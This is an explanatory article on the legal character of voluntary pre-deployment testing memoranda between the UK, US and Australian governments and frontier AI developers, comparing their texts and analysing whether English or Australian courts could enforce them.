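# The legal character of voluntary testing agreements between governments and AI developers

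## What are these testing agreements, and who has signed them?

Under a voluntary testing agreement, an AI company lets a government body examine its models, often before their public release. Testing by outsiders before release is called pre-deployment testing. The agreements concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. The US government announced its first two agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since signed with the United States, and Britain and Australia have published memoranda with some of the same companies.

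The companies take part by choice. Officials and journalists use the same few terms (agreement, partnership, memorandum) for documents with quite different contents, and only some of the texts are public.

### The two institutes

In Britain, the tester is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. IT Pro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services* covered the new name alongside the first British memorandum. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations. They also point out that it cannot legally make a company share a model and relies on developers' goodwill.

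The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute after a 2023 executive order. In June 2025, the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (NIST, 2025). By October 2026, it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The center signed the most recent agreements while it was still called CAISI.

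The US center for AI safety is small and unsettled. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why. Its staff have also started to answer informally to an office of the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to move three senior officials there.

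Developers submit their models for federal testing by consent, and in June 2026 the administration was still pressing Meta to do so. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the company as the last holdout among major US developers. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and others had already submitted their latest models.

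In Britain, by contrast, the companies had been cooperating for years. In September the White House asked for a US review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had now declined twice in a month to submit a model to the British institute. The administration then dropped its request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which drew on an 11 October report in the Telegraph.

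### Why each side wants an agreement

Governments want to know what a new model can do before it is released, but the companies have most of the relevant expertise and all of the unreleased models. Early access gives officials time to prepare for risks such as a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. It also helps them see how their own country's industry compares with others. NIST lists a clear understanding of capabilities and of "the state of international AI competition" among the purposes of its agreements.

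A developer gets security work from specialists. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reports that CAISI, working with AISI, identified security issues in the two companies' systems, and that both companies then published posts describing concrete improvements. This is the government's own account of its usefulness, though it cites the companies' posts in support.

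Developers can buy outside scrutiny from private firms, so the desire for scrutiny alone would not explain their agreements with governments. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) names several private firms, including Apollo Research, that also test Google DeepMind's models. A government can add knowledge that private testers lack, particularly about weapons and hostile states, and NIST's agreements provide for tests in classified environments.

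Goodwill is harder to document, but companies' incentives to cooperate are visible. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes the centre as industry's main point of contact within the US government. Its tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so a company that cooperates with the centre is dealing with an office that also defends its interests abroad. In Britain, the ministry that houses AISI also promotes AI in public services, a market that all three of its memorandum partners would like to serve.

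### How a test runs

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement of 5 May 2026, gives the fullest official description of testing under the US agreements. CAISI evaluates models before their public release and can assess them again afterwards. By that date it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not break the figure down by developer or by stage, so readers cannot tell from it how many models CAISI evaluated before release.

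Developers frequently give the government versions of a model with safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards are the training and filters that lead a model to refuse dangerous requests, such as one for help with a chemical weapon. Reducing or removing them lets testers measure what the model would provide to someone who bypassed them, whereas testing with them in place mainly shows how well the refusals hold. The government may therefore handle a more dangerous version of the model than any customer will get, which is one reason security and secrecy matter so much in these arrangements.

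Evaluators from other parts of government may take part in CAISI's testing, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes to look at AI and national security. CAISI's own evaluations concentrate on what NIST calls demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI has also carried out a joint testing exercise with AISI, which NIST lists among its recent news.

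Findings then go back to the developer. When the first agreements came out in 2024, the US institute planned to send Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements, in close collaboration with the British institute. The 2026 announcement describes the hoped-for result as "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides what to do with the advice. NIST's description doesn't give CAISI a say over whether a model goes on sale.

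### What the documents are

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. If one side breaks its promise, the other can sue, usually for money and occasionally for an order to keep the promise.

A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a signed document that records what two parties intend to do together. Whether it is a contract depends on its content and on what the parties meant by it, not on its title. Governments often sign memoranda with each other, and they sign them with companies when they want to announce a direction before working out the details.

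An access agreement sets the practical terms on which a developer lets a government institute use a model. It presumably covers which version the testers get and for how long, who may use it, how they must protect it, and what they may publish. These agreements usually stay private.

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract not to reveal specified information. It can stand alone or form part of a longer document, so a memorandum that otherwise only states plans could still contain a binding promise of secrecy.

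Soft law is the broadest of these terms. It covers rules and promises that guide conduct although no court will enforce them. People keep to them to protect their reputation, or because they expect something stricter if they do not. A recent example from the same field is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, a set of voluntary safety commitments. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists its signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. ABC News reported that, more than a month later, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

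US law also provides for the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract that federal laboratories may sign with outside partners. CAISI has signed at least one, with the non-profit organisation OpenMined.

### The agreements so far

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first American agreements, which were separate memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. They covered only testing and research. The British memoranda are broader. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) deals largely with AI tools for public services and mentions AISI in only one paragraph, about continuing research. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) deals mostly with economic growth and infrastructure.

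DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) covers subjects from school curricula to automated laboratories and includes a promise to give AISI priority access to the company's frontier models. Its formal parties are the Secretary of State, acting for the Crown, and Google LLC. On the same day, Google DeepMind and AISI announced a second memorandum on joint research.

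The Australian Government (2026) followed with a memorandum that provides for technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute. It belongs on the list more for its form and signatory than for any testing, because Australia was still setting up the institute nearly two months later.

| Date | Parties | Subject | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 August 2024 (announced) | US AI Safety Institute with Anthropic and, separately, with OpenAI | Access to major new models before and after release; safety research | NIST's announcement |
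| 13 February 2025 (signed) | DSIT and Anthropic | AI in public services; continued research with AISI | Full text, from DSIT |
| 21 July 2025 (published) | DSIT and OpenAI | Growth, infrastructure and public-sector use; exchange of technical information | Full text, from DSIT |
| 11 December 2025 (published) | DSIT and Google DeepMind | Public services, science and AI security; priority model access for AISI | Full text, from DSIT |
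| 11 December 2025 (announced) | AISI and Google DeepMind | Joint research on safety and security | Announcements by both parties |
| 1 April 2026 (signed) | Australian Government and Anthropic | Technical exchanges, economic research, infrastructure and skills | Full text, from the Australian Government |
| 5 May 2026 (announced) | CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Evaluation before and after release; research on AI security | NIST's announcement |
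| By 5 May 2026 | CAISI with Anthropic and with OpenAI | Renegotiated versions of the 2024 memoranda | A mention in NIST's announcement |

According to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, the US government has added a separate voluntary scheme since May 2026 for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. The scheme grew out of Executive Order 14409, and the government settled its details in August.

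Governments have also signed agreements with one another. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes an arrangement with Britain for sharing information and testing methods. Britain and Canada announced a similar arrangement in October 2026, in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). These arrangements help the institutes exchange findings, but no developer is a party to them and they give nobody access to a model.

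### Published intentions and private terms

AISI already had access to the developers' models on some other basis when ministers and chief executives signed the British memoranda. It has tested Google DeepMind's most capable models since November 2023, according to Isaac and Larter, two years before the company and DSIT published their memorandum. The memorandum with OpenAI refers to an existing partnership with AISI, and the one with Anthropic refers to research that will continue.

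The published texts also lack the detail needed to run a test. Even the promise of priority access for AISI includes no list of models, timetable or rules for handling the models. Those details must be set out elsewhere, whether in a formal access agreement or something looser, such as an exchange of emails. The research memorandum of December 2025 may contain some of them, but the AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* only outlines it: shared data and ideas, joint publications, and first projects on monitoring models' written reasoning and on AI's economic effects.

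A published statement of intent and an unpublished access agreement are different documents, even when they are between the same company and government. The British and Australian memoranda are published statements of intent. The American documents are harder to classify. NIST called the 2024 documents memoranda of understanding, and a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* said that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI now "reflect updated MOUs". For the three newer signatories, NIST used only the word "agreements" in its announcement, and it did not say whether those documents set the working terms or whether further documents do.

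## What do the published memoranda say?

The four published memoranda are Britain's with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Australia's with Anthropic. None contains the word "testing". The closest reference is in Britain's memorandum with OpenAI, which mentions "evaluating" models in a passage about computing infrastructure. Each memorandum is roughly 800 words or fewer.

Britain has signed similar documents with other AI companies. *Government Departments* (Narayan, 2026), the junior technology minister's answer to an MP's question in March 2026, lists Nvidia, the chipmaker, and Cohere, which builds language models for businesses, alongside these three.

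### The texts side by side

| | UK and Anthropic | UK and OpenAI | UK and Google DeepMind | Australia and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Voluntary, not legally binding; leaves binding agreements unaffected | Same wording | Same, but covers "existing or future" binding agreements | Statement of intent, "not intended to have legal effect" |
| Testing or model access | Research with AISI will continue; no promise of access | Possible new information-sharing programme with AISI; no promise of access | Priority technical access to frontier models for AISI | Technical exchanges; no promise of access |
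| Duration | No clause | No clause | 36 months from the last signature | No clause |
| Ending early | No clause | No clause | No clause | No clause |
| Money | No clause | No clause | No financial commitments; no duty to pursue a commercial deal | No preferential treatment in grants; no clause on spending |
| Procurement | No effect on future decisions | No effect on future decisions | Neither advantage nor disadvantage in future competitions | No preferential treatment |
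| Data | Privacy listed as a principle for public-service tools | No clause | Data protection law applies; personal data needs a separate agreement | No clause on handling data |
| Confidentiality | No clause | No clause | No clause | No clause |
| Disputes | No clause | No clause | No clause | No clause |

None of the four texts has a clause on who may see the test results or what happens if a model leaks. A testing arrangement would most need rules on these points, because a company that hands over an unreleased model, perhaps with its safeguards removed, will want to know both.

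A memorandum of understanding can cover the matters omitted here. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023) with the government's AI regulation team has clauses on supervising staff and recording amendments in writing, defines a security breach, and provides for immediate suspension or termination after a significant one. The institute is a research body rather than a developer, but DSIT could have used similar clauses with Anthropic or OpenAI. Their absence suggests that DSIT did not expect anyone to hand over sensitive material under the memoranda alone.

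Only the DeepMind memorandum has a fixed term. If both sides signed at about the time of publication, it will run until about December 2028. The other three have no end date or review date. None of the British texts has a clause about a successor department, but Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported in July that the government was merging DSIT with the Department for Business and Trade. The DeepMind text names the Secretary of State as acting for the Crown, which should make it easier for a new department to take over.

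Money and data became contentious soon after DSIT published the OpenAI memorandum. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called it "very thin on detail" in Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal* and asked what public data OpenAI could use for training. A DSIT spokesperson replied that the partnership gave the company no access to government datasets. In September 2025, Narayan (2025) gave Parliament a similar assurance in *OpenAI* and added that the memorandum did not commit the government to any spending. These assurances show how ministers understand the memorandum but are not among its terms. The DeepMind memorandum, published that December, has clauses on both money and data.

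All four texts deal with procurement, presumably because a public buyer that has announced a partnership with one bidder can expect complaints from the others. The Anthropic and OpenAI versions say only that the memorandum "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions", which presumably means that the government remains free to buy from whomever it likes. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) states more clearly that taking part will neither help nor harm Google in any competition. The Australian Government also ruled out preferential treatment in regulatory decisions, so Anthropic cannot expect lighter regulation in return for its cooperation.

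### What each company promised on access

OpenAI promised the least to Britain. Its memorandum with DSIT says that OpenAI and the government "will collaborate" to understand and reduce security risks, and that this "may include" expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with AISI, in part by developing a new programme for sharing technical information. OpenAI would therefore have kept to the text even if the programme never appeared. In its own announcement, OpenAI (2025) summarised the contents as "non-binding commitments to explore".

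In their memorandum, Anthropic and Britain's DSIT use a firmer verb, stating that they "will continue their research collaboration" through AISI to understand what AI systems can do and what security risks they pose. But this mainly describes work that was already under way. They set no minimum amount of research and did not specify that AISI would see models before release.

Google DeepMind made the strongest promise. Its work with AISI will involve "providing AISI with priority technical access to its frontier models". Here a company undertakes to give the institute something identifiable, where the other texts only have the parties exploring or continuing. The promise still leaves a good deal open:

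- "Priority" implies that AISI comes ahead of someone, but the parties did not specify whether that means the public, paying customers or other outside testers.
- "Technical access" could mean anything from sending questions to the model over the internet to examining its internal workings.
- "Frontier models" has no definition in the text, so it is unclear who decides which models qualify.
- No part of the phrase requires access before release.

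The promise also appears in a sentence about joint research, so it could mean access for research projects rather than a general right to examine each new model. The government has not clarified the point. Lloyd (2026), answering for the government in the House of Lords in February 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence*), repeated the memorandum's wording almost exactly and added no detail about access.

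The same memorandum is more specific about British scientists' priority access to Google DeepMind's scientific tools, and names four of them: AI co-scientist, AlphaEvolve, AlphaGenome and WeatherNext. The corresponding promise to AISI includes no such list. There may be a good reason for the difference, since the scientific tools already had names, while AISI is mainly interested in models the company has yet to announce. A general description also covers new models as they appear, but it makes it harder to show that the company has not done what it promised.

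The Australian memorandum contains no promise of model access. The parties "intend to cooperate" in several ways, the first being "technical exchanges and collaborations" with bodies such as Australia's AI Safety Institute to develop a shared understanding of AI's capabilities and risks. A briefing by Anthropic's researchers would probably count as a technical exchange, and so might a joint evaluation. Anthropic used the same term in Singapore six months later, but tied it more closely to testing. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) describes technical exchanges to evaluate the company's models for safety and security.

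Anthropic's firmest undertaking to Australia is that it "will align its Australian operations" with the government's published expectations for companies that build data centres. Officials can judge the company's conduct against those expectations, while the clause on technical exchanges gives them no existing standard to use.

None of the four texts specifies which model will be tested, by when testers will receive it or how long they may keep it, and none sets a consequence for failure. In March 2026 an MP asked whether the government had agreed specific, measurable deliverables with the three companies. Narayan's reply (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, identified none and referred the MP to the published memoranda for "full details".

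The lack of targets in the OpenAI memorandum seems to reflect the drafters' choices more than the agreement's voluntary status, which Computing gave as the reason. Two parties can agree on a target, publish it and report on progress without making it legally enforceable. DSIT and the companies could have included a non-binding promise that AISI would receive each new flagship model two weeks before release. They chose a looser text, which gives the public little basis for holding either side to account.

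### What the status clauses mean

The British memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI have identical clauses on legal status. Each document is "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements".

"Voluntary" means that the parties chose to cooperate without a law requiring it. The word would not by itself stop a court from enforcing a document, because people enter ordinary contracts voluntarily too.

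Under English and Australian law, a contract requires an intention to create legal relations, meaning that the parties intended their agreement to be enforceable. Here, the parties recorded the opposite intention with the words "not legally binding". This does not settle whether a court would respect that intention, but the signatories' later descriptions are consistent with it. OpenAI used the term "non-binding" on the day of its announcement, and Lloyd (2025), in *Google*, used the same term when she described the DeepMind memorandum to the House of Lords less than three weeks after its publication.

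In legal writing, "without prejudice to" means "without affecting". If AISI and OpenAI had a contract requiring AISI's staff to keep details of a model secret, the memorandum would not replace or weaken that contract, and AISI could not use the memorandum's non-binding status to excuse a leak. The DeepMind version refers to "existing or future binding agreements", so it also covers contracts that the parties sign later.

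The reference to "any binding agreements" leaves room for other contracts but does not prove that any exist, since lawyers add such wording as a precaution. The testing is older than the memoranda, which is better evidence of further documents, because AISI's staff can hardly have tested unreleased models for years without some agreed terms. The more recent *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026), between the UK government and a company that makes synthetic speech, also builds on an earlier arrangement, a research partnership that ElevenLabs and AISI had announced four months before. The non-binding status of a public text therefore does not show whether the parties' other agreements are binding.

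Australia's memorandum is a statement of intent and "is not intended to have legal effect". On its face this is broader than the British "not legally binding", because it should exclude legal consequences of any kind, not just a duty to perform. But the clause, like the legal test it anticipates, concerns what the parties intended, and they cannot control every consequence that the law attaches to their conduct.

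The Australian memorandum has no "without prejudice" wording, but it also allows for other documents. The parties "may establish separate arrangements" for particular areas of cooperation, provided that these are consistent with the memorandum, but neither party is committed to making any. Unlike the British clause, which protects contracts that may already exist, this one covers documents that the parties may write later. That makes sense because Australia's institute was still being set up when the minister signed. If Anthropic does give the institute access to a model, the terms will probably be in one of these separate arrangements.

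### Are these testing agreements?

Security work takes up one of the four numbered sections in the OpenAI memorandum, one of the three in the DeepMind memorandum, and a single bullet point in Anthropic's British memorandum. The rest of each memorandum covers other subjects. For example, both of Anthropic's memoranda provide for the use of its Economic Index, a body of data on how people use its models at work. Anthropic also agreed in its Australian memorandum to explore expanding its presence in the country.

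"Cooperation memorandum" would be a better name than "testing agreement" for all four. Australia's memorandum gives its officials no right to examine Anthropic's models before release, but readers may assume that it does if it is called a testing agreement. The name could also lead readers to think that AISI's testing of Google DeepMind's models in Britain must stop when the memorandum expires, although that testing began before the memorandum.

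AISI's access to new models depends little on these memoranda, as became clear when the White House asked developers to hold new models back from it. The Straits Times reports that the request has since been dropped. OpenAI's and Anthropic's memoranda with DSIT had no clause for such a situation, so the companies had to weigh their own government's wishes against their relationship with AISI without any guidance in the public documents.

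It is also hard to tell which activities take place under a memorandum. On 18 March 2026, Narayan told Parliament that the government was already working with the companies, and cited OpenAI's collaboration with the Ministry of Justice as an example. Five days later, UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reported that DSIT, replying to a freedom of information request, said it had carried out no trials under the OpenAI memorandum. Both statements can be true, because the reply covered only one department and the Ministry of Justice may have dealt with OpenAI on some other basis. "Trials" here probably means trials of OpenAI's products in public services, so the reply does not show that AISI had stopped testing models. Narayan also mentioned the vulnerabilities that AISI finds in developers' models, but did not say that this work depended on the memoranda.

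Progress on the DeepMind memorandum was also slow at first. In February 2026, Lloyd told the House of Lords that many of the memorandum's commitments were still in their early phases (Lloyd, *DeepMind*, 2026). She gave datasets as an example and did not say whether AISI was receiving its priority access.

The UK government's publicity makes the documents sound more binding than they are. Its web page calls the DeepMind memorandum an "agreement", which is fair in everyday English but could lead a reader to expect a contract. The press release on OpenAI, DSIT's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*, put the status clause in the notes to editors at the end. Its title does not indicate that the government had secured only a statement of intent.

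### The research memorandum between AISI and Google DeepMind

Neither the AI Security Institute (AISI) nor Google DeepMind appears to have published the text of their separate research memorandum. AISI's announcement lists "shared access to data and ideas", while Google DeepMind's, written by Isaac and Larter, also includes access to the company's proprietary models.

The company's list of research topics also includes AISI's two topics, but adds a third that it calls socioaffective misalignment, in which a model follows its instructions correctly but behaves in a way that is bad for human wellbeing. AISI described its own list as "initial", so the difference may just reflect editing.

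Both announcements describe the research partnership as an addition to existing testing. The research memorandum is therefore unlikely to be the original source of AISI's access for testing, though it may now contain some of the terms of that access.

The research memorandum's legal status is unknown, as neither announcement describes it as binding or non-binding. The shared label is weak evidence that it resembles DSIT's memorandum, but its subject matter suggests that at least some of its clauses are binding. Partners who share proprietary models and plan joint publications usually agree in advance who owns the results and what must stay secret, and a company would normally want these promises to be enforceable. If the research memorandum contains such promises, the "without prejudice" clause in DSIT's memorandum leaves them intact.

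## Could a British or Australian court enforce a memorandum?

A British or Australian court would almost certainly not enforce a memorandum if one side simply sued the other for breaking it. The parties to all four published memoranda disclaimed legal force, and English and Australian judges usually respect such a disclaimer. A claimant might do better by arguing from the parties' later conduct, such as handing over one model after another, or by bringing a claim that needs no contract. No court appears to have ruled on a memorandum between a government and an AI developer, so the law has to come from older cases that did not involve AI.

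### Is there a contract on paper?

Under English law, a contract requires an offer, an acceptance, consideration and an intention to create legal relations, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *First principles of contract formation*. The terms must also be certain enough for a judge to apply. In the UK Supreme Court's *RTS Flexible Systems Limited v Molkerei Alois Müller Gmbh & Company KG* (2010), Lord Clarke explained that a court decides these points by looking at what the parties communicated to each other by words or conduct, not at what either privately had in mind.

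Britain's memorandum with Google DeepMind is the best candidate for a contract among the four, because its promise to give AISI priority technical access to frontier models is the firmest. It has no clause choosing a governing law, and the company that is party to it, Google LLC, has its address in California. A British court would therefore have to decide which country's law applied. English law seems the natural choice for a document that a British minister signed about work with British institutions, but Google could dispute this.

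Offer and acceptance are easy to show, because Liz Kendall, as technology secretary, and Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, signed the same text. But much of what they agreed to is tentative. According to the text the UK government published, Google DeepMind "may offer" engineering expertise to departments and "will seek to develop" a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum. If that version never appeared, the company could argue that it had promised only to try.

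Consideration is harder to find. Google promises access to its models, but the parties ruled out any financial commitment by the government and any advantage in procurement. The government contributes only AISI's share of the joint research, meaning its staff's time and findings. That might be enough, since English judges require an exchange but do not ask whether it is fair. However, AISI was already testing Google's models, so the company could argue that AISI's researchers would have done the work anyway and gave nothing new in return for the promise.

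Certainty is a bigger obstacle. Baird, a clothing manufacturer, had supplied Marks & Spencer for thirty years when the retailer ended the relationship without warning in October 1999. Baird sued for £53.6 million, arguing that an unwritten contract required Marks & Spencer to buy reasonable quantities at reasonable prices and to give three years' notice before it stopped. In *Baird Textile Holdings Ltd v Marks & Spencer Plc* (2001), the Court of Appeal rejected the claim without a trial. The court had no objective standard for working out a reasonable quantity or price, so it would have had to write the contract itself.

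A judge asked to enforce "priority technical access" would face much the same problem, since the parties didn't define the phrase. A claimant's best reply is *Hillas v Arcos*, a 1932 House of Lords decision that the judges in *Baird* discussed. Timber buyers had an option to buy a fixed quantity of wood for delivery in 1931, but the option didn't describe the kind or quality. The Law Lords took the missing description from the parties' contract for the previous season, which had specified a fair mixture.

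A judge might also find the meaning of "priority" in AISI's past dealings with Google DeepMind, if the company had always given the same kind of access at about the same time before each release. Baird's thirty years of trade with Marks & Spencer did not help it, because Marks & Spencer had decided each year's orders afresh and followed no formula. Outsiders do not know whether Google DeepMind has followed a consistent practice or decided on access separately for each model. When an MP asked for measurable deliverables, the minister did not identify any, which suggests that the parties have not written down a standard either.

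### The effect of "not legally binding"

English judges presume that people who make a business deal intend it to be binding. In *Edwards v Skyways Ltd* (1964), an airline had told the pilots' association that it would make an "ex gratia" payment to pilots who lost their jobs, then refused to pay one of them. The judge ruled that in a business deal, the side denying an intention to be bound must prove there was none. The airline failed to do so, because "ex gratia" showed only that it did not admit that it already owed the money.

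Later judges have kept the burden on the party who denies an intention to be bound. The New Law Journal's *Attrill and others v Dresdner Kleinwort Limited and another company* reports a 2012 High Court ruling with the same rule, and explains that a party who relied on the appearance of consent should not lose out because the other secretly felt uncommitted. The burden is heavy where there is an express agreement in an ordinary commercial context, according to *Back to first principles*, a note by the law firm RPC. Where there is no express agreement, the claimant has to prove that the parties intended to be bound.

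The presumption may not cover a ministry and a company that plan joint research, since Edwards was suing his employer for money, while DSIT was carrying out government policy. This hardly matters, because "not legally binding" is clear enough to meet even a heavy burden. Unlike "ex gratia", which an airline can say and still mean to pay, the phrase has no second meaning.

The leading authority on clauses of this kind is *Rose and Frank Co v J R Crompton and Bros Ltd* (1924). Two English paper manufacturers and their American distributor had signed a document about future sales of carbonising paper. It stated that it was not a legal agreement, that no law court would have jurisdiction over it, and that each party "honourably" pledged to carry it out. When the relationship broke down and Crompton refused to supply some orders, the distributor sued. The trial judge thought the clause contradicted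 the rest of the document and disregarded it, but the House of Lords gave effect to it, so the distributor could not enforce the general arrangement.

The distributor, Rose & Frank, did win on the orders that Crompton had already accepted, because each was an ordinary contract of sale. *Rose & Frank v Crompton*, a summary of the case, explains that the honour clause did not cover those sales, so the distributor could claim damages for the accepted orders that Crompton had not filled.

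In AI testing, the memorandum corresponds to the general arrangement, and the handover of a particular model corresponds to an order. If AISI and Google DeepMind signed terms for the use of one unreleased model, a court could enforce those terms even though it would not enforce the memorandum. The memorandum's "without prejudice" clause allows for this.

Official statements made then and since would make it still harder to argue that the parties meant to be bound. In its press release, DSIT (2025) repeated that the memorandum was not legally binding. British ministers have treated other memoranda in the same way. In a written answer from January 2026, which appears as Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026), Kanishka Narayan described the US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal as a memorandum that creates no legally binding obligations and called it a "political and policy-level understanding".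 Google DeepMind committed in its own memorandum to supporting that deal.

Foreign Office guidance on memoranda advises drafters to write "will" where a treaty would have "shall". The guidance is for agreements between states, but DSIT's memorandum with Google also mostly uses "will". The exceptions are two sentences on data, under which shared data "shall be handled" lawfully and no personal data "shall be processed" without a separate agreement. A court would probably give the change of verb little weight, given the clause on legal status. Data protection law applies to both parties in any case.

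### Could repeated handovers create a contract?

A clause denying legal force is not always decisive, because the parties can abandon it through their conduct. *RTS* is the main example. RTS, an engineering firm, was to build automated production lines for the dairy company Müller for £1,682,000. Work began under a short letter of intent while the companies negotiated a full contract, and the letter expired in May 2005. Clause 48 of the draft contract said the contract would not take effect until each side had signed a copy and exchanged it with the other.

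RTS and Müller never signed their draft contract. By 5 July they had settled essentially all the terms, and RTS carried on working while Müller paid instalments of the price. On 25 August they agreed that RTS would deliver one production line before the other, and neither suggested that there was no contract to vary. When they later went to court, the trial judge found a contract on some of the draft terms, but the Court of Appeal found no contract. The UK Supreme Court found a contract on all the agreed terms, because by 25 August both companies had unequivocally given up the requirement of signature. It added that they should have agreed first and started work later.

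The same might happen to AISI and Google DeepMind, since both have been performing for years. The Supreme Court called performance "a very relevant factor" in favour of a contract, though not a conclusive one. It also was not convinced that RTS would have done the whole job with no terms at all. It is at least as hard to believe that a company would hand over an unreleased model with no terms. Once both sides have carried out a vague bargain, a judge can also more easily fill gaps in it or treat them as unimportant.

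The arguments against enforcement are stronger, at least for any continuing duty to hand over models. Müller and RTS both wanted a binding contract, and clause 48 only postponed it. DSIT and Google stated that their document would not be binding. The Supreme Court required unequivocal conduct before finding that the parties had given up clause 48, and it noted that courts do not find this lightly. A court would presumably require conduct at least as clear before it disregarded a statement that a document is not binding.

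Google DeepMind's conduct also has other explanations. The judges in *Baird* relied on a rule from earlier shipping cases that a court will not infer a contract from conduct if the parties would or might have acted in the same way without one. Google DeepMind was giving AISI access before the memorandum existed. It may want the testers' expertise or the government's goodwill, and it may be acting under an unpublished access agreement. Any of these would explain the next handover without a contract based on the memorandum.

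A court would also have to identify the terms. RTS and Müller had an agreed price and detailed provisions on liability, which DSIT and Google lack. An earlier case, *British Steel v Cleveland Bridge*, is closer in this respect. A steelmaker had started deliveries while the two sides were still arguing over who would pay for lateness and defects. The judge found no contract, since the steelmaker would never have accepted unlimited liability just by starting work. A court might likewise find that a developer had not accepted unlimited liability for delivering a model late, or that a government institute had not accepted it for a leak its staff allowed.

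A court would most likely reach a result similar to *Rose and Frank*, finding a contract for some individual handovers but none for the relationship as a whole. Similarly, in *Baird*, Marks & Spencer's orders for each season were contracts, and the Court of Appeal contrasted the companies' willingness to make them with their failure to make a long-term one. If AISI accepted a model on stated conditions about who could use it and for how long, a judge could find those conditions binding, but AISI would gain no right to the next model. Duties of confidence can also protect a model's secrets without a contract.

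### Government announcements in Australia

Australian contract law starts from the same principles. A textbook summary from Thomson Reuters cites *Edwards* for the presumption that business agreements are binding, and *Rose and Frank* for the rule that a written clause can displace it. Australian judges have also considered claims by companies that a government policy had created a contract.

In June 1946 the Australian government announced a subsidy for manufacturers that bought wool for use in local factories. It wanted to hold down the price of woollen goods after wartime controls on wool sales ended. Australian Woollen Mills bought large quantities of wool and received large payments. Two years later the government ended the scheme, calculated what it had owed each manufacturer, and concluded that it had overpaid the company by £67,282. The company repaid the money and then sued, arguing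 that the announcement was an offer that it had accepted each time it bought wool.

The company lost *Australian Woollen Mills Proprietary Limited v The Commonwealth* (1954) in the High Court of Australia. The judges gave the example of a man in Sydney who tells a friend in Melbourne that he will pay him £1,000 when he arrives in Sydney. The friend travels there the next day. These facts alone do not prove a contract, because the friend may have been coming anyway and the man may just have been announcing a gift. If the man had first said that he urgently needed his friend in Sydney, and the friend had objected that the trip would cost him money, the £1,000 would look like payment for the trip. A useful test is whether the person making the promise asked for the act, openly or by implication.

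The government had not asked anyone to buy wool. The Australian judges also considered that the announcements came from public bodies dealing with a problem left by the war, and that the money was public. If ministers had meant to take on a legal duty to pay, the court would have expected them to seek authority from Parliament. The Privy Council in London, which then heard final appeals from Australia, upheld the decision in *Australian Woollen Mills Pty. Ltd. v. The Commonwealth* (1955).

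Unlike an announcement to an industry, Australia's memorandum with Anthropic is a signed document between two named parties, so a court would more easily see two sides to the arrangement. The court would still have to find that each side gave something in exchange. Anthropic made a fairly firm promise about data centres, but the Australian Government (2026) gave no clear promise in return and reserved the right to deal with other companies in similar ways. Even without the sentence denying legal effect, it would be hard to identify what Anthropic received in return for its promise.

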